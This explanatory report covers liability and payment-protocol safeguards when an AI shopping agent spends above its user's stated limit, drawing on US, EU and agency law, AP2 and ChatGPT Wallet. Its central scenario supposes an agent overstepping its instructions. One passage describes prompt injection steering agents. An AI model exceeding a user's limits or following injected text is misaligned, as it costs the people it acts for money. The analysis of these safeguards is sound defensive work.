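The rules for theft are very different. *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* (Sonbuchner 2021), an article by a Federal Reserve examiner, describes a customer who loses a debit card, has $400 stolen the next day and reports it almost three months after the bank sent the statement. The report comes too late to require the bank to carry out its usual investigation, but the customer still bears only $50 of the loss. The bank also has the burden of proving that a disputed transfer was authorized.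 In 2019 the CFPB faulted USAA Federal Savings Bank for rejecting claims simply because customers had dealt with the same merchant before. By the same reasoning, a history of purchases through an AI agent should not be enough to prove that the agent, rather than a thief, made the latest one.

### Credit cards and Regulation Z

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, gives the laptop buyer more grounds to dispute the charge. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines unauthorized use as use by someone who is not the cardholder and lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority", where the cardholder receives no benefit. State law determines whether that person had authority.

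A cardholder's liability for unauthorized use cannot exceed $50 or the amount spent before the issuer learned of the problem, whichever is less. For online orders, it is usually zero. Under the official comments, an issuer cannot impose any liability when someone without authority orders online using only the card's number and other printed details.

However, the cap helps only if the use was unauthorized. Another comment covers a cardholder who gives a card to a family member or coworker, who then "exceeds the authority given". The cardholder is liable for the whole transaction unless they had already told the issuer that this person could no longer use the card. The comment was written about people, but its reasoning applies equally to software, because the cardholder chose whom or what to trust. The user may therefore lose $950 if their own AI agent buys the laptop, even though they might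 lose nothing if a thief bought it online.

The user has a separate right to dispute a charge for goods "not accepted" or "not delivered" as agreed, which CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* treats as a billing error. The official examples include the wrong goods, the wrong quantity, late delivery, and goods the customer refused because they did not comply with the contract. The right does not cover complaints about the quality of goods the customer accepted.

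The user can't easily claim that the goods were not delivered "as agreed", because the merchant delivered the right model at the price in the order. The agreement that counts is the one with the merchant, and the $800 limit was only in the user's instruction to the software. A claim that the goods were "not accepted" is more promising if the user sends the box back unopened. But in the comments' example, the customer had a reason under the contract to refuse the goods. The user would have to argue that there was no contract, and an issuer's disputes department may not want to decide a question of agency law.

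Under a third right, a cardholder whose dispute the merchant fails to resolve can raise against the card issuer any claim or defense they have against the merchant, except tort claims. A user whom the contract does not bind should therefore be able to raise that defense against the issuer and withhold payment. If the merchant can prove that the agent had apparent authority, the user has no such defense against the merchant or the issuer.

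This right applies only if the user has first tried in good faith to settle the matter with the merchant and the purchase cost more than $50. The purchase must also have taken place in the user's home state or within 100 miles of their address, and state law decides where an online sale happened. The right covers only what the user still owes on the purchase when they first complain, so someone who had already paid off $600 of the $950 could withhold no more than $350.

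### Consent and proof in the European Union

Under article 64 of the Second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The directive has no general exclusion for payers who gave someone else their card or password, although carelessness with either can matter later.

If a customer denies having authorized a payment, article 72 makes the bank prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. A record that somebody used the card or banking app does not necessarily prove that the customer consented.

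Whether the user can get a refund depends largely on who approved the amount. European banks must usually carry out two independent checks on an online payment, such as verifying the user's phone and fingerprint, and link them to a specific amount and payee. If an agent orders a laptop for €950 and the user approves that transfer in the banking app, the user has consented, even if they barely glanced at the figure.

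If the software completed the checks with the user's credentials, the user can say that they never consented to more than €800. The bank will probably answer that it received consent in the agreed form and did not know about the €800 limit. It may add that sharing the credentials was gross negligence, which can make the user bear the whole loss under article 74. The directive has no special rule for AI agents, so a court could rule for either side.

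Article 76 gives the user another argument if the software paid by card. It allows a refund of an authorized payment that went through the merchant, if the authorization did not specify the exact amount and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. A user who had authorized "a laptop, at most €800" seems to meet both conditions. The merchant can argue that the real authorization was the checkout order, which stated exactly €950. Article 76 does not cover ordinary bank transfers, because the payer initiates those.

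EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement in November 2025 on a regulation to replace these rules. It includes a transition period, so the directive still governs payments in late 2026.

### Transfers by businesses

American businesses have less protection than consumers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, covers commercial payment orders and wire transfers. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a code that must accompany each order. Tang explains that if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, even an unauthorized order generally binds the customer.

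Suppose a small firm gives its purchasing software a payment code and an $800 limit, and the software sends $950 to a laptop dealer. The bank verifies the code and makes the payment, and the firm bears the loss.

The firm could have protected itself by giving the bank the limit in writing. Under section 4A-202, a bank can hold a customer to an unauthorized order only if it has also complied with any written restriction the customer placed on payment orders. An $800 limit in the bank's records therefore protects the firm much better than the same limit in a prompt.

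### The argument over who should pay

At the November 2026 conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, panelists discussed how banks could learn what a shopper had delegated to an AI agent, since banks see only what the agent spends. According to PYMNTS, they also discussed how shoppers' grounds for disputing an agent's purchase differ between credit and debit cards.

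In one New York enforcement attorney's opinion, AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. But Regulations E and Z divide losses between customers and financial institutions, and neither entitles the user to a refund from the AI provider.

Banks have reasons for not wanting these losses, since they did not choose the software and cannot easily tell whether an agent overspent or the customer changed their mind. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) quotes two industry leaders who said that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting AI agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for their payments, and that it wants a human to approve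 money leaving an account. Banks also have a commercial interest in keeping the agents out. According to Albu, lenders have told regulators that AI agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more.

Several banks have now put the risk on customers in writing. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a blog post based on a TechCrunch report, lists Citi, PNC and Citizens as the latest, after JPMorgan and Bank of America. Citi's terms make customers responsible for what outside AI tools do with their accounts, even if a hacker steals the credentials from the tool. Customers don't take on this extra liability when they use Citi's own AI agents. The bank can presumably see the instructions its own agents receive, which justifies some difference, but the exemption also gives customers a reason to avoid Citi's competitors.

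For the $950 laptop, such terms change little, because Regulation E already leaves a debit customer with the loss. The rules differ for hacking. Under the comments on Regulation Z, a transaction by someone who obtained the card through fraud is unauthorized use. An agreement can reduce the cardholder's liability but not raise it above the cap. The statute behind Regulation E similarly prevents consumers from signing away their rights. A bank that relied on its new terms to refuse a hacked customer's claim might well lose. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services attorneys expect litigation, and PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are looking at whether banks are being unfair to customers.

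Merchants often pay when a credit card customer wins a dispute. The issuer credits the customer and recovers the money through a chargeback from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. Tang warns that customers who dislike what an AI agent chose have an incentive to describe the goods as not accepted or not delivered as agreed. The Merchant Risk Council, a trade association, expects chargebacks over wrong sizes, misread preferences and buyer's remorse. A merchant with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose its ability to take cards. Large merchants can use contracts to pass this risk to the company running the AI agent, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

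The laptop merchant's complaint seems fair, since it shipped what the order described. But the merchant can reduce the problem, for example by showing the user the price and refund terms before the software pays.

The card networks have begun to regulate these purchases. According to Tang, Visa requires companies that enable payments by AI agents to register with it, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match that instruction, and keep records. A company that follows the rules probably avoids fines from the network, but its customers can still sue it. The records could help an issuer see that the user had set an $800 limit, but they do not entitle the user to a refund. Tang describes no new right to dispute purchases that exceed the software's instructions. American Express goes further, and Kiplinger calls it the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect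 purchases by AI.

### The laptop paid for in three ways

The table covers cases where the software exceeded a limit known only to the user and the provider. The European example uses the same figures in euros.

| Payment | Deadline for the user | Deadline for the bank or issuer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debit card | 60 days after the bank sends the statement | 10 business days, or up to 90 days if it provides temporary credit | No refund |
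| US credit card | 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement with the charge | Two full billing cycles, and at most 90 days | The user owes $950 unless they validly refused the laptop or have a defense against the merchant |
| EU bank transfer | Without undue delay, and at most 13 months after the payment | The end of the next business day, if the payment was unauthorized | No refund if the user approved €950; uncertain if the software did |

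A debit card user can dispute a payment by phone, and the bank cannot require them to try the merchant first. If the bank needs more than 10 business days to investigate, it generally has to put the $950 back in the account in the meantime. The bank must prove that the payment was authorized, but a user who complains that "my AI agent spent too much" has already supplied most of the proof. If the bank finds no error, it can take the $950 back.

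With a credit card, the user should write to the issuer. If the issuer sends the statement on March 1, the letter has to arrive by April 30. The issuer must acknowledge it within 30 days, unless it has already resolved the dispute. Until the dispute is resolved, the user can withhold the $950, and the issuer may not try to collect it or report it as overdue. An issuer that fails to follow the procedure generally has to credit the disputed amount, even if the user's claim was weak.

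The user's best chance is to refuse delivery or return the laptop unused, ask the merchant for a refund, and write to the issuer before paying the bill. None of these procedures helps much if the user wants to keep the laptop and recover only the extra $150. The issuer can correct a charge that differs from the order, such as $1,000 for a $950 laptop, but here the charge matched the order.

A European user who never approved the payment should tell the bank at once. If the bank accepts that the payment was unauthorized, it must refund the full €950, not just the €150 above the limit. But a consumer still within the 14-day withdrawal period will usually do better to cancel the sale, because the right to cancel doesn't depend on who approved the payment.

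## Who bears the loss when the AI agent itself cannot pay

If the bank refuses a refund and the merchant keeps the money, the user may still have a claim against whoever caused the overspending. A human legal agent who overspends is usually liable for it. An AI agent has nothing to pay with, so either someone else must be held liable or the user bears the loss.

### What a human agent owes

In the leading common-law case, from 1857, a land agent agreed to grant a longer lease than the owner had authorized, according to isurv's case summary *Collen v Wright*. The would-be tenant recovered damages from the agent for breach of the implied warranty of authority, which is an agent's implied promise that they have permission to act for someone else.

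An agent who exceeds their authority rarely promises in words that they have it. *Sullivan v. Mancini*, a 1925 Connecticut decision, quotes a textbook that describes the warranty of authority as a fiction. Courts invented it because an agent who innocently exceeds their authority has not committed fraud, but harms the third party as much as one who has.

An agent who breaches the warranty of authority is liable even if honest and careful. In the Court of Appeal's *Knight Frank LLP v Aston Du Haney* (2011), Lord Justice Tomlinson confirmed that liability is strict and quoted the usual reason, that authority is "peculiarly within the agent's knowledge". A third party can, by contrast, make its own enquiries about the principal's reliability. The warranty is narrow, however. The surveyors in that case claimed £70,500 from a man who had ordered a report for a company and got its name slightly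 wrong. They lost because nothing showed that he wasn't acting for the company, and he had not guaranteed its exact name.

Section 6.10 of the American Restatement contains the same warranty. *Breach of Warranty of Authority* (Ham, 2026) lists three exceptions: the principal ratifies the deal, the agent gives notice that it does not warrant its authority, or the third party knows the agent lacks authority. A third party who should have known but did not can still sue. The agent also does not breach the warranty if apparent authority binds the principal.

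In that last situation the merchant keeps its sale and the user has to pay. But the user can seek to recover the loss from the agent, because section 8.09 of the Restatement, in Open Casebook's text, requires agents to stay within their actual authority. A human agent can therefore have to pay however the contract dispute is decided.

If the principal refuses to ratify, section 179 of the German Civil Code (in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation) lets the merchant demand either performance or damages from the agent. For performance, a human agent might have to buy the laptop for $950. If the merchant instead sells it to someone else for $900, the agent would owe the $50 difference as damages.

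An agent who did not know they lacked authority owes only what the merchant lost by relying on the deal, up to the deal's value to the merchant. If the deal was worth $50 and the merchant had spent $30 on shipping, the agent would owe $30. If the merchant had spent $70, the agent would owe $50. The agent owes nothing if the merchant knew or should have known that the authority was missing, so German law is harder on careless merchants than the Restatement is.

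AAOIFI's clause 8/2, which can make an unauthorized agent the buyer, has no lighter rule for honest mistakes.

### Three ways to measure the loss

The user's claim is harder to quantify than the merchant's. It would be $150 for the laptop if the agent had to repay whatever it spent above the limit, as in Riedl and Desai's courier example.

Under AAOIFI's clause 6/3/2, in the text from IM Research, the agent would owe only $50. The clause applies when an agent pays more than both the principal's limit and the market price, and it requires the agent to repay the difference between the purchase price and the market price. An agent that paid $880 for the $900 laptop would therefore owe nothing under this clause, despite exceeding the $800 limit.

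A third possibility is to return the whole $950 to the user and leave the laptop with the agent, as the Ottoman Majalla does.

| Measure | Who keeps the laptop | What the user has paid in the end | What the agent has lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess over the limit | The user | $800 | $150 |
| Price above the market | The user | $900 | $50 |
| The whole price | The agent | Nothing | $50, if the laptop resells for $900 |

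The $150 measure gives an agent a reason to obey the limit even when the market price is higher. But it can overcompensate the user, who gets a $900 laptop for $800 even if no seller would have accepted that price.

The $50 measure protects the user against a bad bargain. AAOIFI explains it by comparison with an investment manager whose client sets a minimum profit. A manager who sells for less has to guarantee only the market price, not that profit. Clause 6/3/1 also lets the principal reject the purchase, so the measure matters mostly to users who have decided to keep the laptop. Without that right, the measure would seem too lenient, because an agent could ignore every limit and owe nothing as long as it paid the market price.

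Returning the whole price protects the user's freedom not to buy. It suits a user who had only $800, for whom a refund of $50 or even $150 might come too late to pay the rent. It also puts the resale risk on the agent. If an opened laptop sells for only $700, the agent loses $250.

None of these measures is right for every user. The case for $150 is strongest when the user would have found another seller at $800, or when the agent had promised to keep to that price.

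### A debt that nobody owes

An agent can pay these sums only if it has money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that an AI agent cannot owe anything, so the law must assign a human agent's duties to someone else. One candidate is the deployer, the business that configures and uses the software. European legislation does little to settle who is liable, because the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive.

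The law has dealt before with agents who cannot be made to pay, and it has not always put the loss on the same party. Under section 179 of the German code, an agent with limited legal capacity, such as a teenager, is generally not liable for acting without authority, so the merchant has nobody to sue if the principal refuses to ratify. AAOIFI's clause 3/2/1 allows an older child to act as an agent but makes the principal solely responsible for the contractual commitments. Roman law sometimes took a middle course, capping a master's liability for an enslaved person's dealings at the value of a fund.

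Unless a rule makes someone else pay in the AI agent's place, the user bears the loss if the contract is binding and the merchant bears it if not, subject to any bank refund.

Under the reasoning in *Knight Frank*, the provider would be a natural party to hold liable in place of the AI agent. The merchant cannot see the $800 limit in the user's chat, but the provider has it in its systems. If the provider's software sends a merchant a message that the user has authorized an order, a court could treat the provider as warranting that the message is true.

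A claim for breach of warranty faces two obstacles. If the software fills in the user's name and card number, nobody has claimed to be acting for someone else, so there may be no warranty to breach. The Restatement also allows an agent to disclaim the warranty, so a provider could attach a disclaimer to every order its software sends. A merchant that accepted such orders would have agreed to take the risk, even if nobody there had read the disclaimer.

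A provider's contract with the user does not necessarily settle who bears the loss either. Wagman reports that the terms for OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet leave delivery and returns with merchants and preserve existing rights to dispute card payments. Those rights do not clearly determine who pays when the software makes a poor purchase. Product liability law, which Wagman cites as a model for dividing losses along a supply chain, also fits poorly because it mainly covers injuries and damaged property, and buying an overpriced laptop causes neither.

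### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

Economists often argue that the loss should fall on the party that could have prevented the mistake at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to take the precaution. *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen, 2004) applies this test to agents who make mistaken contracts and cannot pay for them, perhaps because they are poor or have fled.

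In Rasmusen's model, *f* is the probability of a mistake and *X* is the loss it causes. The principal spends *c*<sub>p</sub> on preventing mistakes and the third party spends *c*<sub>t</sub>. The aim is to minimize *fX* + *c*<sub>p</sub> + *c*<sub>t</sub>. Spending more on care reduces *f*, but each additional dollar reduces it by less.

The principal can usually prevent mistakes more easily than the third party, because the principal chose the agent, wrote the instructions and decided how closely to supervise. In an American case from the Civil War, a buyer told an agent to pay an average of 30 cents a pound for cotton and not to take ownership until delivery at Memphis. The agent bought 144 bales at 40 cents, and 90 of them burned before anyone could load them onto a boat. The Supreme Court made the buyer pay. Rasmusen explains that it was impractical for the seller to stop and ask about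 the agent's secret instructions.

The third party has the advantage of being there when the agent makes the deal. In Rasmusen's example, an agent offers $700 for a $400 refrigerator in return for slightly faster delivery. The seller knows it is dealing with an agent and can easily tell that something is wrong. An offer of $450 would be much harder to recognize as a mistake, so Rasmusen would make the principal bear small overpayments and the seller large ones. The $950 laptop is much closer to the $450 refrigerator than to the $700 one.

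The seller also bears the loss if it knows that the agent's authority depends on a fact the seller could easily check. In another example, a buyer tells a sheep farmer that an agent may buy once the price of wool abroad reaches a certain level. If the farmer takes the agent's word for the price, the farmer cannot hold the buyer to the deal. A merchant that receives a signed mandate capped at $800 can check the limit even more easily, because a checkout program can do in a fraction of a second what was impractical for the cotton seller.

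Rasmusen compares only the principal and the third party because the agent cannot pay. An AI agent also has a provider, which can often pay and controls much of what a human agent's principal would control. The user chooses the product and writes the instruction, but the provider selects the model, tests it, and decides whether the software must check the total before it pays.

Suppose AI agents make 1,000 purchases with a stated limit, and 20 exceed it, at an average loss of $50 per overrun. In Rasmusen's terms, *f* is 0.02 and *X* is $50, so the expected loss is $1 per purchase. These figures are invented for illustration.

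| Precaution | Cost of the precaution | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The provider's software compares each total with the limit | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Users check each order before payment | $500 | $200 | $700 |
| Merchants ask for confirmation of each order | $700 | $250 | $950 |

On these figures the provider should bear the loss. Suppose instead that the users ask for "something nice" without giving a limit, so the provider has no number to check, and that 20 disappointing purchases again lose them $50 each. If asking every user a series of questions cost $600 and left $200 in losses, the total would be $800. If users could add a maximum price themselves for $200 worth of effort, leaving $300 in losses, the total would be $500, and the users should bear the loss. The test therefore places the loss on the provider when the agent breaks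 a limit, but not necessarily when it misreads what the user wanted.

### The case for and against each party

Wagman names five parties that could bear the loss when an agent spends within its authority but not as the user wanted: the user, the provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the offers and the payment firm. The same five could bear the loss when the agent breaks an express limit.

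The best argument for leaving the loss with the user is that the user chose to delegate and benefits from it. The user also knows best what they want. But the laptop buyer had already stated a limit, and could have done little more without approving the purchase personally, which is the work they wanted to avoid.

The provider could have stopped the $950 order with a simple check. It also sees errors across many users, so it can notice patterns that no single buyer would. The main argument against making the provider bear the loss is that the liability is large compared with its income. Wagman notes that OpenAI is not taking a cut of Wallet transactions at launch, so it would have no fee from the laptop sale to offset a $950 refund. It would have to recover the money through subscriptions or other charges.

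The merchant did nothing obviously wrong, and making it pay for hidden limits on an agent's authority would encourage it to refuse AI agents altogether. But it is often best able to reduce the loss afterwards, because reselling laptops is its business. It may get $900 for a returned laptop that the user could sell for only $700. The merchant could therefore take the laptop back, and the provider could cover the merchant's $50 loss on resale plus the cost of the return. That would protect the user's choice not to buy while keeping the total loss small.

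If a platform ranked the $950 offer first because the seller had paid for the position, it may deserve blame and could fairly owe the $50 above the market price. It has a good defence to the other $100, because ranking an expensive offer first does not force anyone's software to exceed a limit.

A payment firm can block a charge automatically and may handle purchases made through many AI agents. If the user had set an $800 cap with the firm, probably no one could have prevented the loss more cheaply. Without such a cap, the firm sees only a valid credential and an ordinary price, and it would have to interrupt many legitimate purchases to catch an unauthorized one.

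### Rules and contracts that could move the loss

The European Law Institute's model rules on digital assistants come closest to a general scheme for provider liability. They cover both the contract under which a consumer gets the assistant and the purchases it makes. According to the institute's announcement, they also cover suppliers' liability to third parties, so a merchant that lost a sale because an assistant malfunctioned might be able to claim from the supplier. The rules scale businesses' obligations to their size.

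Participants at the European Law Institute's webinar discussed suppliers as the "best risk avoiders", which is the same idea as the cheapest-avoider argument. Sophia Tang objected that some of the liability provisions might be too burdensome for suppliers and discourage innovation. That concern is reasonable for open-ended liability, but less so for a rule that covers only numerical limits the software can check.

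Businesses can allocate these losses by contract without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers clauses that two companies, or the users of an online marketplace, could adopt. Its main clause on attribution makes each party bear the effects of its own approved system, with several possible exceptions for an "unexpected outcome". The version dated May 28, 2026 is a working draft that the European Law Institute's governing bodies have not approved.

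The definition of that phrase would decide the laptop dispute. The draft has three versions:

- An action is unexpected if it falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract between the parties. A buyer's private $800 limit would not count unless the contract included it.
- An action is unexpected if the parties could not reasonably have expected it from that kind of system. Both sides could argue about this for some time.
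- An action is unexpected if it deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract. On this version the buyer should win.

The companies must also choose among four options for what happens next. One releases the buyer automatically. Two require prompt notice to the seller, and under one of these a buyer that delays is bound. The fourth lets the buyer object to an action it could not reasonably have expected, but then leaves the two companies to review it together, so a seller that refuses to agree could apparently keep the sale.

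The draft treats a company more harshly if it uses an unapproved system. In one version, that company bears the effects of whatever the system does and must compensate the other side for its losses. The companies can add a term that stops the one using the unapproved system from relying on the exception for unexpected outcomes.

These terms mostly move the loss between buyer and seller. They bind only the parties to the contract, so an AI provider that has not signed owes nothing under them. A buyer that wants the provider to pay needs a separate promise from the provider.

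Private rules can lead to wide adoption of a precaution, as they did in the card industry. When the industry introduced chip cards, it made whichever party had not adopted them bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. Wagman describes this as a powerful incentive to upgrade. A similar rule for AI agents could put the loss on a provider that did not send the user's limit with the order, and on a merchant that received the limit but ignored it.

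The comparison works less well when an agent misreads the user's wishes. Anyone can check whether a shop had a chip reader, but nobody can determine from records whether a hotel 40 minutes from the beach was a sensible choice. The chip rule also applied within an industry that already had common rules, whereas AI providers, merchants and banks have not yet agreed on who belongs to the system. Wagman doubts that they will settle liability by themselves, because each would prefer another party to pay.

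### What provider liability would cost

If providers always paid, users would have less reason to be careful. Someone might type a limit they did not care about, wait to see what the software bought, and claim $150 whenever it went over. According to Rasmusen's analysis, a rule that puts the whole loss on one party gives the other no reason to take care, and splitting the loss gives both too little. The alternative is to look at what each party did, as courts do in negligence cases. The provider could owe compensation for a broken limit unless the user caused the problem, for example by approving the higher price without reading it.

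Vague instructions provide no clear standard for deciding whether the software made a mistake. A provider that had to compensate every disappointed user would be compensating people for differences in taste. It would probably respond by asking more questions or refusing open-ended requests, which would make the product worse for users who were happy to let it choose. Limiting automatic compensation to departures from stated prices, dates and quantities would avoid most of these problems, but it would leave the user in Wagman's holiday example without a refund for the hotel.

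The provider would also pass on its costs, so careful users would partly pay for other people's complaints. In the illustrative example, checking the limits and covering the remaining losses costs 20 cents per purchase, or $200 for 1,000 buyers. Suppose that 30 of those buyers also complain, most of them only because they regret the purchase, and that each complaint costs $15 to investigate. That adds $450 and brings the total to $650, slightly less than the $700 it would cost if users checked their own orders.

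Insurance can spread the losses, and Wagman argues that a clear rule would make the risk easier to price. But errors by the same software are correlated, unlike house fires in different cities. A faulty update could make an AI agent ignore spending limits for thousands of customers in one night, leaving an insurer with all the claims at once. A small provider might find such cover expensive or unavailable.

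In Islamic finance, the validity of a provider's guarantee can also depend on which losses it covers. AAOIFI's clause 5/2 makes an agent responsible for losses from its own misconduct, negligence or breach of terms, so a promise to repay overspending should be acceptable if the provider is the legal agent. But the clause also repeats a ban on combining agency and a personal guarantee in one contract. A promise in the agency contract to cover every loss, even when the software had followed its instructions, could therefore be invalid. The provider could still give that guarantee voluntarily and independently of the agency contract.

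## What payment permissions record today, and how AI agents still go wrong

If the payment for the $950 laptop fails because it is over the limit, nobody has to bear a loss. Google, OpenAI and the card networks have built systems for payments by AI agents. Some can refuse a payment that breaks the user's limits, while others ask the user first or mainly keep records for a later dispute.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

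The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of technical rules that AI providers, merchants and payment companies can build into their software. Google launched it in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardized passkeys.

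AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of signed mandate in the current version, 0.2. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how much it may pay and by what method. Each can start as an "open" mandate, which sets limits, and ends as a "closed" one, which covers a specific order. A user who is present when the agent buys approves the closed mandates directly.

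| Mandate | Who signs it | What it contains | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | The user | Acceptable merchants, items and quantities | The merchant |
| Closed checkout mandate | The user if present, otherwise the AI agent | The exact order, which the merchant has also signed | The merchant |
| Open payment mandate | The user | Limits such as a price range, a budget, permitted cards and payment dates | The credential provider, the card network and the merchant's payment processor |
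| Closed payment mandate | The user if present, otherwise the AI agent | The exact amount, the merchant, the card and a link to the order | The same three |

The credential provider is the company that supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet. If the user wants the $800 laptop but will be asleep when the agent buys it, the purchase goes through six steps:

1. The AI agent turns the request into limits: the laptop's product ID, a quantity of one, some acceptable merchants, a card and a maximum of $800. It must repeat back to the user what it thinks they want.
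2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that runs ordinary code and no language model, shows the user these limits. The user confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen signs the two open mandates.
3. The agent fills a cart while the user is away. The merchant signs an order that states the contents and the price.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own digital key. The open mandates name that key, so a thief who copies them cannot use them without it.
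5. The credential provider compares the payment with the limits. It must refuse $950 and return an error, but at $790 it can issue a payment token, a substitute for the card number.
6. The merchant checks the items and its own name against the open checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. Both then issue signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all these checks to run in deterministic code, even if the company doing them also uses AI agents. A plausible reason from the laptop buyer's agent for paying $950 would therefore make no difference. The merchant must also reject an order with extra items, so an agent could not add a separate service plan to the laptop order.

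The protocol's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or elsewhere makes a language model follow someone else's instructions. They therefore treat every AI agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker. Prompt injection could still steer the agent toward a poor offer, but the limits would cap the damage.

All this protects the user only if the agent has to pay through the protocol. An agent that can also use a card number saved in the browser could spend $950 at any ordinary checkout.

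### Limits that the protocol cannot express

The price limit applies to the final amount of the transaction. A $790 laptop that costs $850 after tax would fail the check, even if the user was thinking of the price before tax.

Refund terms are a bigger gap. The merchant in the documentation's sample order, for a pair of sneakers, states a 30-day return policy, but none of the protocol's standard limits covers returns, so a $790 laptop with no right to a refund could pass every check. Companies can add new kinds of limit if they define how software should test them.

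One of the documentation's examples has a similar problem. A user asks for two concert tickets as soon as they become available, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. There is a field for price but none for closeness to the stage, and the agent can hardly list acceptable tickets by ID before they go on sale. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet a request may require the user to come back and confirm the purchase. That is sensible, but the tickets may have sold out by then.

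The protocol's date limit controls when the payment takes place, so it would not stop an agent from booking a flight for the wrong weekend.

The price limit, the field that matters most to the laptop buyer, works only if both sides read it in the same unit. The documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, and one example writes $200 as 20000. Another example gives a maximum of 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. If the user's $800 limit were written as 80000 cents and a wallet read the number as dollars, the wallet would allow up to $80,000. Testing should catch a mistake that large.

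Repeat purchases are another weak point, because a cap on one payment doesn't stop an agent from buying two $790 laptops in separate orders. The protocol forbids the agent to try again with the same open mandate until the agent receives a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. Payment companies may reject overlapping attempts, but the protocol doesn't require them to, so preventing duplicate purchases depends largely on the code around the agent's language model. For regular purchases such as groceries, the user can set a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget, but somebody then has to keep a running total.

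The current version also leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it doesn't specify whether a second agent may spend the user's money.

### What the merchant sees and what the signature proves

The standard limits in the checkout mandate cover merchants and items, while the price limit is in the payment mandate. The designers separated them for privacy, so that each company sees only what it needs. A merchant could therefore complete the process without seeing the $800 limit, although its payment processor would see it. If a payment above the limit went through, the merchant could say that it didn't know about the limit, unless the law treated the processor's knowledge as the merchant's.

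The signature also may not be the user's own. The protocol allows the AI provider to sign for the user with the provider's key, and the key in the documentation's sample mandates is labelled as an agent provider's. Such a signature shows only that the provider vouched for the user's approval. If the user remembers typing $800 but the mandate contains a maximum of $1,000, the main evidence against the user would come from the company that the user wants to hold responsible.

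A mandate with the user's genuine signature can still be wrong, because the agent drafted the limits. If the agent misunderstood the request and the user confirmed the limits without reading them carefully, the mandate records the agent's misunderstanding instead of what the user wanted.

In a dispute, the two mandates and their receipts can show what each party saw. AP2 sets out how to check that nobody has altered them and that they belong to the same order. It does not cover how to resolve the dispute, who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the documents or how to retrieve them. The protocol can block a $950 payment in advance, but if one gets through, its records only help someone else decide who pays.

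### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI took a simpler approach with ChatGPT Wallet, which requires a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, OpenAI, 2026). It was the company's second attempt at payments by AI agents, and Wagman notes that it had shelved an earlier checkout inside ChatGPT the same year. At launch, the wallet was open only to adult US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro with eligible American cards. They use it through "dots", OpenAI's personal AI agents.

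Once the user has saved a card, a screen shows what the agent is trying to buy in each order, the full price and the card it will charge. The user confirms the order with Face ID or something similar, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026). The approval leaves a record of the authorized purchase. The payment network issues a token only after this approval, and the token has its own card number, security code and expiry date. Neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details.

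A user who asked for a laptop at $800 or less would therefore see the $950 total before paying. The three things the user reviews do not include refund terms, so a user who accepted that price might not know that they could never return the laptop.

The system enforces the approval but not the original instruction. A user who taps through the screen without noticing the price has approved $950, and the record will support the merchant's version of events. The $800 limit would appear only in the earlier conversation. People who approve many small purchases may well stop reading the totals, much as they stop reading terms and conditions.

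A merchant can also charge more than the approved total unless the network ties the token to that total. If the merchant overcharges, the record can only help the user challenge the charge afterwards.

OpenAI leaves most errors to merchants and the card's existing dispute process. Its example of an eligible dispute is a defective item, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). A buyer would have a much harder time disputing the charge for a laptop that works but cost too much.

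The wallet can also fail to complete a purchase that the user approved. Merchants have spent years training their fraud filters to stop automated checkouts. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that OpenAI's guidance asks websites to recognize Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots. The tokens work with existing checkouts, but a merchant's risk software may still decline or cancel the order. Some businesses deliberately refuse agents, including United Airlines, which announced two days before the launch that it would block them from booking tickets.

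OpenAI expects users to eventually let agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or periods. Wagman welcomes this and calls an agent that needs approval every time "a faster checkout button, not an agent". But the change would remove the approval step, which now shows the user the $950. OpenAI would then need limits that software can enforce, as AP2 does, and would have the same trouble with preferences that do not fit in a data field.

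### The card networks

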